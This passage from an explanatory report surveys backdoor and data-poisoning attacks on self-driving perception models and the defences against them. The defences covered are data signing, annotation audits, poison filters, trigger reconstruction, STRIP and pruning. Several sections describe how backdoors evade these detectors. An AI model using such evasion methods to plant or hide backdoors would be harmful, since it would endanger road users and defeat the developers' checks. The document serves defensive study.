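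CHAI, another attack that needs no poisoning, uses signs with misleading text to manipulate models that process images and text. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that CHAI made a drone choose an unsafe roof to land on in 68.1% of cases, and in 92% of cases in a closed-loop simulation. The closed-loop feedback may not explain the whole increase, because the setups may have differed in other ways.

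Neither comparison gives a factor for converting a backdoor's open-loop score into a crash rate. Gupta and Passerone therefore propose that closed-loop benchmarks report collisions, time to collision, emergency braking and lane departures as well as attack success.

### Would an attacker choose a backdoor?

Sceptics can point to many attacks that need no access to training. Gupta and Passerone conclude that a vehicle's sensor inputs are the most exposed route of attack in practice, because cheap objects such as printed signs or lights can be enough. In one experiment they cite, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80 km/h. CHAI's printed signs worked 81.8% of the time on the driving model DriveLM.

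Most criminals also have more profitable targets than a driving model. They can steal data or disrupt a company's cloud systems without waiting for a car to meet a trigger, and these attacks can also affect a whole fleet. Upstream (2026) estimates that 61% of the 2025 incidents could have affected thousands to millions of vehicles, devices or other assets.

| Method | Access needed beforehand | What has to happen on the road | Possible reach |
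|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch or text sign | Usually knowledge of the model, or a similar one to practise on | A car's camera sees it clearly | Cars that pass it |
| Sensor spoofing | Knowledge of the sensor | The attacker sends false signals from nearby | Cars within range |
| JackZebra | The victim's model or a similar one | The attacker's car stays ahead of the victim | One car at a time |
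| Backdoor | Training data, training or weights | The trigger appears | Every car with the model that meets the trigger |
| Cloud intrusion | Stolen credentials or a software flaw | Often nothing | Up to a whole fleet |

The main argument for using a backdoor is that one change can reach every car that receives the model and remain unused for years. Gupta and Passerone say that attacks on models are harder to carry out at first, but that an attacker can reuse a compromised component across many vehicles. They consider tampering with a model's logic the most direct safety risk among attacks on models, because a backdoor lets the attacker choose when it takes effect.

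This advantage is limited. If the trigger is a physical object, someone still has to put it in front of each victim, and a printed adversarial patch can also fool many cars that share a model. A naturally occurring trigger could affect cars in many places at once, but the attacker would not control the timing. Waiting is also risky because an update could weaken the backdoor without the attacker knowing.

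A sign or a false sensor signal is therefore usually easier for someone who wants to cause a single crash. A backdoor makes more sense for an insider or a state that already has access to the supply chain and wants to choose its victims later.

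## How can a training set be kept clean and checked for poison?

A developer who holds the training data can catch poisoned samples before a model learns from them. Hashes and signatures show whether anyone has changed the data since the vehicle recorded it. To find samples that were wrong from the start, the developer has to inspect the annotations or search for statistical traces of a backdoor. The developer can also train the model in a way that limits the effect of a few undetected poisoned samples.

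### Hashes, signatures and change logs

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file that changes when the file does. A developer who stores the hash of every image and annotation can recalculate the hashes before training and find any file that has changed since.

A hash tree combines these fingerprints into one. It hashes the files' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root is left:

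parent = H(left hash, right hash)

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of a dataset's files in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. For the 3,626 images in TuSimple's training set, this takes 12 rounds. Someone who has the root can then check one image with about 12 other hashes instead of the whole dataset. The tree has to include the annotations, or an attacker could redraw a lane boundary without changing the root.

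An attacker who can change the files may also be able to recalculate the hashes. A digital signature on the root exposes the change as long as the attacker does not have the signing key. The earliest place to sign is the recording vehicle. Its computer can hash each clip together with the time, the position and the camera's serial number, and sign the result with a key that never leaves a protected chip. The signature does not reveal tampering that happened before signing. A clip still gets a valid signature if an attacker placed cones beside the road or inserted a false video signal between the camera and the recorder.

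*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises them sign the revision. It also recommends recording all changes in a ledger whose entries cannot be edited or deleted, so that nobody can alter the data unnoticed. The developer should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

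The annotation system should keep every earlier version of a label and log which account changed it, when, and who approved the change. Annotators should not be able to approve their own changes, and neither the annotator nor the approver needs to be able to start a training run. Someone who steals both accounts could still change labels and approve the changes.

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone calculated the hash, so an image that was poisoned before then will still pass the check.

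### Following one altered image

Suppose an image of a right-hand bend with two traffic cones enters the training set, and the model learns from it that the lane turns left. Which check catches the image depends on how the attacker poisoned it.

| What the attacker did | Result of the hash and signature checks | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted the cones into the image on its way from the car | The vehicle's signature fails | Checking signatures on arrival |
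| Edited the stored annotation file | The hash does not match | Checking hashes before training |
| Edited the file and recalculated the hash tree | The root does not match the signed root | Checking the signature on the root |
| Redrew the lane through an annotator's account | Everything matches | A second annotator |
| Sold the developer an image with the lane already redrawn | Everything matches | A second annotator |
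| Hid a left-hand bend that appears when software shrinks the image | Everything matches | Viewing the image at the size the network receives |

Developers could check for the shrinking attack with little effort by also showing annotators the shrunken images. The agencies' guidance helps because it recommends storing every permanently resized or cropped copy as a new entry and documenting the change. If the software shrinks images only temporarily during training, the developer has to save some of the shrunken copies for inspection.

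### Checking the annotations

The most thorough way to find redrawn lanes is to have two people annotate every image independently and compare the results. This roughly doubles the cost of annotation, and the developer has to decide how much two honest annotators' drawings of the same lane may differ. The second annotator should work for a different company, because a dishonest contractor could give both annotators the same false instructions.

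A developer can check annotators by mixing hidden test items into their work. These are images whose correct annotations are already known. They expose careless annotators and anyone who mislabels many images. An annotator who mislabels only images with the backdoor trigger would pass, unless some test images happen to contain it.

In a random audit, an expert rechecks some of the finished annotations. If k of N images are poisoned and the expert checks n of them, the chance that the sample contains no poisoned image is

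P(none) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The table shows this chance for a dataset of 3,626 images. The two poisoned amounts are the largest and smallest that Han and colleagues used when they redrew lane boundaries.

| Images audited | 100 images poisoned | 20 images poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 57% |
| 300 | 0.02% | 18% |
| 500 | Less than 0.001% | 5% |

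An audit of 100 images would therefore probably expose the larger attack but miss the smaller one, even though its 20 poisoned images were enough to turn the predicted lanes by 16 to 25 degrees. The developer would have to check about 500 images, or 14% of the dataset, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 20.

The figures assume that the expert recognises every false annotation. If the expert recognises only 80% of them, the chance that an audit of 100 images misses the larger attack rises from 6% to about 10%. Clean-label poison can pass an audit of any size because its annotations look correct.

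A developer is more likely to find poisoned images with the same effort by auditing images that share an unusual object. Suppose cones appear in 200 of the 3,626 images, including all 20 poisoned ones. Checking 100 of those 200 at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing every poisoned image. The developer has to think of the right object, but rare objects are a sensible place to start because a trigger works best when it seldom appears in correctly labelled images.

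An audit rarely finds all the poisoned images at once. When it finds one false annotation, the developer can use the change log to find and recheck everything that came from the same account or supplier.

### Activation clustering

Statistical filters look for poisoned samples without anyone inspecting each image. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) introduced one in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They reasoned that a backdoored network classifies both a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger sticker as speed-limit signs, but responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in the first case and to a stop sign and a sticker in the second. This difference should show in the network's activations, the values that its internal units produce for an image.

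The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run each training image through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the images by label and compress each image's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split the images with each label into two groups of similar activations.
5. Decide whether one of the groups is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the grouping method, k-means, produces two groups even from clean data. The most reliable test Chen and colleagues found was to train a new network without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. The new network would still recognise genuine speed-limit signs, but would classify many of the poisoned images as stop signs.

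They also tried two tests that need less computation. The first compares the sizes of the groups, since clean images tend to split fairly evenly while poisoned ones form a small group of their own. However, one clean class of handwritten digits split 30 to 70, close to the 29 to 71 split of a class of warning signs with 30% poison. The second measures how clearly the groups are separated, and it gave the warning signs the same score with and without poison.

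For the main traffic-sign test, the researchers cropped signs from the LISA dataset's video frames, added a trigger resembling a Post-it note to some stop signs and labelled them as speed limits. With 15% and 33% of a class poisoned, the method separated the poisoned signs from the clean ones without error. It was almost as accurate on digits. Grouping the digits by raw pixels was right only 58.6% of the time with 10% poisoning, so the method's accuracy came from using the network's learned features.

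Chen and colleagues could not test the filter on traffic-sign data with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, because they could not implant a working backdoor at those levels. But other researchers have implanted backdoors with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

Once the filter finds the poisoned images, the developer can either remove them and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training. For images of digits, continuing took 14 passes through the corrected images, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

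### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image an outlier score instead of sorting images into groups. They too train a network on the untrusted data and examine one label at a time. For each image xᵢ with that label, the score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the list of features that the network calculates for the image, and R̄ is the average of these features over all images with the same label. The vector v is the direction in which the features vary most around that average (the top singular vector of the centred features, R(xᵢ) − R̄). The score is the squared distance of the image from the average along that direction.

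Suppose 95 clean speed-limit signs have a value of 0 along the direction v, and five stop signs mislabelled as speed limits have a value of 10. The average is 0.5. Each sign's score is its squared distance from that average, so the clean signs score 0.25 each and the poisoned ones 90.25, a difference that can expose the poison. The poisoned signs also help determine v, because the gap between the two groups is the largest variation in the data.

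The developer then removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the maximum number of images they think an attacker could have poisoned. If that maximum is 250, they discard 375 images, at least 125 of them clean. If the developer sets the maximum too low, some of the poison will stay in the dataset.

The tests of the filter used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In most of the main tests, one round of filtering removed all or nearly all of the poison. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the retrained network misclassified 2.0% of images with the trigger, down from 74.2% before filtering. A network trained on clean data misclassified 1.2% of them.

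Tran and colleagues also proved that the filter can separate the two groups if

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the clean and poisoned images, σ² is a limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label. At a share of 10%, the averages have to be about 8σ apart. At 1% the distance is 24σ, and at 0.1% it is 77σ. The filter may still work at smaller distances, but the proof then offers no guarantee. Rare poison is therefore harder to find with certainty, even though it can be enough to implant a backdoor.

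### What the filters miss

Both filters depend on poisoned images having different features from clean ones with the same label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images made to resemble the target class in the network's features. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The researchers specified which class the filter should examine and let it flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and at best it found almost half.

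Very small triggers can also be a problem. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clean and poisoned features cannot be separated well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. Tran and colleagues also tested single-pixel triggers, so the result probably depends on the filter and other details of the attack as well.

Some filters are designed for clean-label poison. One of them, Deep k-NN, compares each image's label with the labels of the images whose features are most similar. A speed-limit sign altered by feature collision has features close to those of stop signs, so most of its neighbours have a different label, and the filter removes it. An attacker who knew about the filter could look for another way to hide the poison.

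*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that nobody can define a poisoned sample without assuming something about the attack or the data, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. For example, filters that look for separate groups of features fail if the attacker makes the groups overlap. Filters that look for samples that conflict with the rest of the dataset can miss clean-label poison.

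Rare classes can cause problems for filters even when the attack is simple. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a dataset with ten digit classes and made nine of them smaller than the tenth. They then relabelled some images from the smaller classes as the tenth and added a trigger to them. The table shows the share of poisoned images that each of three filters found.

| Size of the common class relative to a rare one | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
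|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61.8% | 88.1% | 98.9% |
| 10 times | 57.2% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 100 times | 31.5% | 33.3% | 100% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

SCALE-UP's perfect result at 100 times is misleading because the filter also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. Lin and colleagues also found that the same number of poisoned images gives a higher attack success rate when the data is imbalanced. They mention rare traffic signs and road anomalies as examples of classes that driving datasets underrepresent.

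Their own filter, RPP, examines each image separately. It adds random noise to the image several times and measures how much the network's class probabilities change:

score = average over the noisy copies of max |p(x) − p(x + noise)|

The maximum is over the classes. A trigger tends to keep the network predicting the attacker's class despite the noise, so a low score is suspicious. The developer uses a small set of images known to be clean to choose the threshold and limit the share of false alarms. With a limit of 5%, a developer might still have to recheck about 180 clean images in a set of 3,626.

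Lin and colleagues report that their filter detects poisoned images more accurately than existing defences on five image-classification datasets, none of which contains driving scenes. They also prove that the filter will detect a poisoned image if a mathematical condition holds, but the proof does not cover every attack. The filter also needs a preliminary network that has already learned the backdoor.

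### Filtering detection, lane and lidar data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures group images by label, but an image for an object detector may contain 20 boxes with different labels. If the attacker deletes the box around a pedestrian, the pedestrian has no label to be grouped by. Lane boundaries have no class label. Abbasi and colleagues therefore warn that defences for classifiers do not automatically carry over to object detectors and segmentation models.

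In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch institute TNO tested poison filters on images for detecting vehicles. They collected a small dataset of military and civilian vehicles and added visible patches as triggers. The backdoor worked only when they poisoned a substantial part of the data, so they questioned how practical the attack was. They tried filters designed for poisoned images and filters that factories use to find product defects, and judged both kinds inadequate.

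Liezenga and colleagues therefore built their own filter around an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so the filter cuts each image into slices and looks for slices with a large reconstruction error. They report that it separated clean and poisoned images better than the existing methods and needed less time and memory. The filter does not need the model that the developer wants to train, and its autoencoder can learn from images of other subjects.

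The filter looks for conspicuous patches. It could miss the triggers that worked against lane detectors, because two ordinary traffic cones or a patch of mud might be easy to reconstruct. It also checks only the images, not their labels, so it would not detect a deleted bounding box or a redrawn lane if the trigger was a real object.

Some other defences do work with object detectors, but they act later instead of cleaning the dataset before training. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, which looks for triggers in new images by changing their backgrounds and checking whether the detections stay the same. *ODPure* (2026) assumes that the defender has no access to the training data.

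*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested a filter for models that learn from captioned images, using CC3M, a web dataset of about three million image-caption pairs. The researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the most suspicious scores and trained the CLIP model from scratch on the rest. Most poisoned pairs scored clearly differently from clean ones, and the model's performance on clean data barely suffered, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of noisy data in web collections. A carmaker could lose more by discarding the most unusual 10% of its recordings, because those may include the rare road scenes that the model most needs.

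These studies did not test lane annotations or lidar data. Driving recordings do offer other evidence that a developer could compare with the labels:

- If an annotated lane bends left but the recording car followed the road to the right, the annotation is suspicious.
- If the box around a car suddenly shrinks between two lidar frames, someone may have altered it.
- If a pedestrian has a box in the frames before and after but not in between, a person should check the middle frame.

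An attacker would have to alter several kinds of data consistently to pass checks that compare labels with the rest of a recording. These checks would not catch a clean-label attack in which the labels agree with everything else in the recording.

### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer can also limit the effect of any poison that gets through. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, divides the training set into separate groups and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every new image. Each sample belongs to only one group, so a poisoned sample can affect only one model.

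Suppose 50 models vote on a sign, and 40 choose "stop" while 10 choose "speed limit". Each model that changes sides reduces the lead by two votes, so the attacker has to change

(40 − 10) / 2 = 15

votes to produce a tie. With 14 poisoned samples added to the dataset, "stop" is certain to win, and with 15 it still wins if the developer settles ties in its favour. This holds for any trigger and any label, and nobody has to find the poisoned samples. The guarantee applies to one image at a time, so a sign on which the models voted 27 to 23 would have almost no protection.

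If images are assigned to groups by their hash, altering an image can move it to a different group and affect two models, which halves the number of alterations the vote can tolerate. Assigning images by a fixed file number avoids this.

The smallest lane attack by Han and colleagues used 20 images, more than the vote is guaranteed to withstand. Twenty images spread at random over 50 groups would reach about 17 models on average, and 100 would reach about 43. The attack might still fail, because one or two poisoned images may not be enough to implant a backdoor in a model.

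For driving data, it might be better to keep all the frames from each recorded drive in one group. An attacker who supplied a single drive with 500 poisoned frames would then affect only the model trained on that group. The guarantee would hold up to a certain number of poisoned drives instead of poisoned images, so it would offer little protection against a malicious annotator who worked on many drives.

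The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each of the 50 models trains on only 2% of the data, which for TuSimple would be about 73 images. Starting every model from the same pre-trained model would help, but a backdoor in that model could then affect all 50 votes. The car would also have to run 50 models on each camera frame, unless the developer used fewer models and accepted a weaker guarantee.

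A classifier suits this method because every model outputs a class from the same list. Fifty object detectors would return different numbers of boxes in slightly different places, so the developer would need a rule for matching boxes that refer to the same object. A simple majority might also be the wrong standard for braking if only half the models detected a pedestrian. For lanes, the developer could take the median position of each boundary point, but the models may also detect different numbers of lanes.

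The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a looser version of this idea, using the consensus of several distinct models so that the majority stays accurate if poison affects only some of them. But if the models share training data, the same poisoned samples can affect all of them.

### Current guidance and standards

The agencies wrote their guidance mainly for defence companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, but most of it also applies to carmakers. Besides signing and logging data, they ask developers to run anomaly detection before training and to repeat data cleaning before every training or fine-tuning run. They also suggest requiring dataset suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, though such a certificate depends on what the supplier has detected. The agencies consider it impractical to prescribe exact filtering methods for web-scale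 data, and call the work a "best-effort endeavor".

Two pieces of their advice are weak against backdoors. They suggest adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned samples, but extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments. They also treat sudden, large changes in a model's performance as a sign of an attack, and slow changes as a sign that conditions have drifted away from the training data, but a backdoor causes neither kind of change while its trigger is absent.

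ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its parts cover terminology, quality measures, management requirements, a process framework that includes labelling, and governance. A company could use it to set limits for annotation errors and assign responsibility for checking them. The series covers data quality in general, so a dataset can score well on accuracy and completeness and still contain 20 carefully poisoned images.

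Provenance formats record where data came from in a form software can read. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, structure and licence, and can include a hash for each file. Content Credentials attach a signed history to an individual image or video, including its origin and later edits. The agencies recommend them but caution that this history cannot show whether the content is true. A carmaker would also need to link each image to its annotation history, because an image with a perfect provenance record can still have a lane annotation in the wrong place.

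## How can a finished model be tested for a backdoor, and can it be removed?

A carmaker that buys a trained model often cannot filter the training data because the supplier does not share it, but the carmaker can still examine the model. Software can search for a trigger, compare the model's weights with those of other models, or look for suspicious inputs while the car is driving. These methods have found many backdoors in image classifiers. They work much less well on the models that drive cars, and a model that passes every test may still contain a backdoor.

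### Reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse

In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, proposed a way to search for backdoors using the effect of their triggers. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored sign classifier label any sign as a speed limit sign, while a clean classifier would need a much larger change to the image. The method therefore finds the smallest change that makes the model assign images to each class, then checks whether one class needs far less change than the others.

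A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Adding the trigger to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. For each class t, the software searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

mean of L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

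over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t. The second term, in which |m| is the sum of the mask's values, penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images. Jin and colleagues use a version with a third term, which favours smooth patches over scattered pixels.

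The search needs the model's weights to calculate gradients. It also needs some correctly labelled images, but these do not have to come from the training set.

A classifier with 43 types of sign produces 43 masks. The outlier test then compares their sizes:

index = (median size − size of this mask) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. If the median mask size is 100 and the MAD is 10, the scaled deviation is 14.8. A class with a mask size of 40 then has an index of (100 − 40)/14.8, or about 4. This is above the threshold of 2, so the test flags the class as the attacker's probable target. A class with a mask size of 80 has an index of about 1.4 and is not flagged.

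Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, including a classifier of German traffic signs. All six had an index above 3, while every clean model had one below 2. The traffic-sign trigger was a white square that covered 1.6% of the image, and the search reconstructed it in the right place and at nearly the right size.

The 95% confidence associated with an index above 2 applies to a single class, although it is sometimes taken as confidence that the model has a backdoor. If the 43 mask sizes followed a normal distribution, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one class in a clean model would fall below the limit. The clean models in the experiment did better than this. However, in a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 clean classes along with the backdoored one.

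### How an attacker can stay below the threshold

The outlier test assumes that the trigger is small, that most classes have no backdoor, and that the trigger works on every kind of image. Wang and colleagues found that, on traffic signs, the test failed once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. It also became unreliable when the attacker targeted more than 8 of the 43 classes.

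A trigger that works on only one class is a more serious problem, because an attacker may want only stop signs to be misclassified, as in the BadNets experiment. To find such a trigger, the developer has to search every pair of original and false classes, or 43 × 42 = 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues found a backdoor of this kind in a digit classifier this way, but did not try the method on traffic signs.

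Later attacks evade the test in other ways. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a backdoored model had a maximum index of 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse found no real trigger for any class when the backdoor was part of the network's structure. The test cannot examine an image encoder directly because an encoder has no classes. *BadEncoder* (2021) reports that classifiers built on a backdoored encoder also had indices below 2.

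According to Abbasi and colleagues, such results fit a general pattern in which reconstruction works against a patch that the attacker reuses on every image, but works less well when the trigger changes with the image or the attacker has altered the weights directly.

Testing is also harder when a backdoor becomes active only after the model is converted to low precision. In stable runs in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Neural Cleanse gave such models an anomaly index below 2, its threshold for flagging a backdoor, before conversion. After conversion, the index was above 2 for both traffic-sign models, but the reconstructed triggers did not resemble the real one.

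*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) tested a similar attack and measured detection by AUC, the chance that a test gives a backdoored model a higher score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Neural Cleanse scored above 0.7 in only 7 of 36 settings.

The search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstruction that looked like an aeroplane and made the model output "aeroplane". A clean classifier would probably give the same output.

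### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested backdoor detection on a larger scale in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because buyers often cannot see how a supplier trained them.

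In each round, NIST and its partners prepared a collection of clean and backdoored models. Research teams developed detectors on one part of the collection and submitted them as software. NIST then ran the software on models the teams had never seen, on machines without internet access, so the teams could not inspect the test models by hand or adjust a detector during the test. The rounds began with image classifiers and later included object detectors, reinforcement learning agents and large language models.

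With a collection like this, one can train a classifier to detect backdoored models. Each training example is a model labeled "clean" or "backdoored", and the input is a set of statistics calculated from the model's weights. The trained detector can classify a new model quickly, without running it on any images.

Reese and colleagues found that this kind of weight analysis worked best on small models, when the teams had similar models for reference. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction took much more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Adapting a detector to another field, such as from images to text, took substantial extra work. A carmaker would therefore need clean and backdoored versions of a comparable driving model to build a weight-based detector,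 and could not assume that a detector for sign classifiers would work on the driving model.

The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without any tampering. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit such a weakness in the same way as a planted trigger. A carmaker would want to fix either kind, but finding a weakness does not prove that the supplier was dishonest.

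False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector finds 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 10 of 1,000 models contain a backdoor, the detector will flag nine of those and about 50 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. A carmaker should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### Checking inputs with STRIP

Another approach is to look for the trigger in the images that reach the model. STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, blends each new image with many clean ones and runs the model on every blend. The answers usually vary because blending obscures the original object. If they hardly change, a trigger may be overriding everything else in the image.

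STRIP measures this variation by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. Suppose the model gives one blend of a clean sign probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for three classes. The entropy is about 1.5 bits. If a trigger makes the model 99% sure of one class and leaves 1% for another, it is only about 0.08 bits. The software averages the entropy over all the blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold, which the developer sets using clean images.

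Gao and colleagues reported almost no errors on small images, including traffic signs. In a car, even a low rate of false alarms would be a nuisance. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of clean frames and the camera supplied ten frames a second, a false alarm would occur every ten seconds on average. With 100 blends per frame, the car would also have to run the model 1,000 extra times a second. The car would need a safe response to alarms, since braking at every one would create a new danger.

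### Lanes, paths and manoeuvres

Han and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse or STRIP on their lane detectors because the detectors have no classes. Neural Cleanse needs a target class for each search, and STRIP needs a predicted class. Trajectory predictors and planners that output a path have the same problem.

A developer could instead search for the smallest pattern that turns the predicted lane by, say, 20 degrees. This is mathematically possible, but it would produce only one pattern, with no masks from other classes to compare it with. The pattern might be a backdoor trigger or an ordinary adversarial patch, which can also fool a clean model. To tell which it is, the developer would have to run the same search on several clean lane detectors of the same design.

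Some triggers are also harder to search for than others. A mask over pixels can represent a sticker, but it describes two cars overtaking at once poorly. A search for manoeuvres would need to vary the cars' positions and speeds over time, and the search tool in the BADControl tests rarely found the dangerous sequence. For models that change size, the developer would also have to repeat the search for many subnetworks, as in the VillainNet experiments.

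### Detectors, segmentation and vision-language models

A backdoor can make an object detector miss an object instead of misclassifying it. *Django*, a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, adapts trigger reconstruction to this problem. A trigger affects some bounding boxes much more than others, so the search gives more weight to the most affected boxes. Shen and colleagues tested the method on 168 models and reported accuracy gains of up to 38% over six earlier methods.

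TRACE, the 2025 method that changes the background of an image, checks individual inputs instead of the model. The paper reports an AUC about 30% higher than that of earlier defences, and resistance to attacks designed to evade the method. Neither result shows how well TRACE would cope with a trigger that occurs naturally on the road.

The evidence from road-scene segmentation is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues adapted three run-time checks to models that label every pixel. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to an image and compares the results, and Beatrix checks the network's internal features for unusual statistics. The table shows the ranges across the six attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed.

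| Check | AUC | Share of triggered images found |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.43–0.52 | 4–11% |
| TeCo, most sensitive setting | 0.48–0.61 | 12–38% |
| Beatrix, largest class in the image | 0.51–0.53 | 1–8% |
| Beatrix, cars only | 0.50–0.66 | 0–55% |

Most of these results are close to what guessing would achieve. Zhang and colleagues say this is probably because the attacks change the labels of only some pixels, so they barely affect statistics for the whole image. The best result came from an attack that relabels pavement as road, which changes a large area.

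Vision-language models are even harder to test because the false answer can be any sentence. A developer of a driving model could narrow the search to a few dangerous answers, such as advice to accelerate or brake suddenly, but the search would still have to cover combinations of images and wording. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them, because there are too many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

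One newer defence is applied while a developer fine-tunes a vision-language model. It varies the training images and text and discourages unusually strong activations, which makes the model less likely to learn a fixed trigger. This can protect a carmaker's own fine-tuning from poisoned data, but it does not test whether the supplier's model already had a backdoor.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning

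A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the model by pruning or unlearning, as well as by fine-tuning it on clean data. Pruning switches off neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. Unlearning adds a reconstructed trigger to clean images and trains the model on them with their correct labels. In the toy sign detector, this training would push the trigger's weight w back towards zero.

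Wang and colleagues compared these methods on their backdoored traffic-sign classifier. Unlearning took only one pass through a tenth of the original training data, with the trigger added to a fifth of those images.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 92.0% | 95.7% |
| Pruning 30% of neurons in one layer | About 91.5% | Almost 0% |
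| Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger | 92.9% | 0.14% |
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 90.1% | 0.19% |

Fine-tuning on clean images reduced clean accuracy by 4.5 points and left the backdoor almost intact. Pruning did less damage when applied to a different layer, the last convolutional one. Removing at most 8% of that layer's neurons reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all four models with BadNets-style backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

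The repair's success depends on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the real one. In a face-recognition model that other researchers had backdoored by a different method, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A developer who could test only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded. Unlearning worked better on this model, reducing the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

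If an attacker has planted several triggers for the same class, one search may find only one of them. Wang and colleagues put nine triggers in a traffic-sign classifier and had to repeat the search and repair three times before the success rates of all nine fell below 5%.

### Pruning a lane detector

Fine-pruning, a 2018 method, works without a reconstructed trigger. It removes the neurons least active on clean images, on the assumption that some of them respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the model. Han and colleagues applied it to their backdoored SCNN lane detector. The table shows the share of predicted lane points that were correct in the version with redrawn boundaries.

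| Neurons removed, of 1,024 | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 70.5% |
| 200 | 93.6% | 70.3% |
| 300 | 88.2% | 67.1% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 63.4% |

Pruning did not remove the backdoor. Accuracy fell both with and without the trigger, whereas removing the backdoor would have raised accuracy with the trigger towards the figure without it. After the researchers removed 400 neurons, the detector had lost almost 17 points of ordinary accuracy and the trigger still caused errors. The version with correct-looking annotations gave a similar result. These figures come from one layer of one detector, and Han and colleagues do not report the effect of the fine-tuning step separately.

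They also tried to undo the image-scaling attack with a median filter, which smooths the image. In their example, the trigger was still visible after filtering.

In newer experiments, pruning also did little, but fine-tuning worked better than before. When Zhang and colleagues removed up to 10% of the channels in the last layer of a segmentation model, the attack success rates hardly changed. Fine-tuning on clean images equal to 10% of the data reduced the success rates of their six attacks from 91–98% to 49–58%. With only 1% clean data, the rates fell by less than 4 percentage points. Fine-tuning also almost erased Ni and colleagues' football backdoor.

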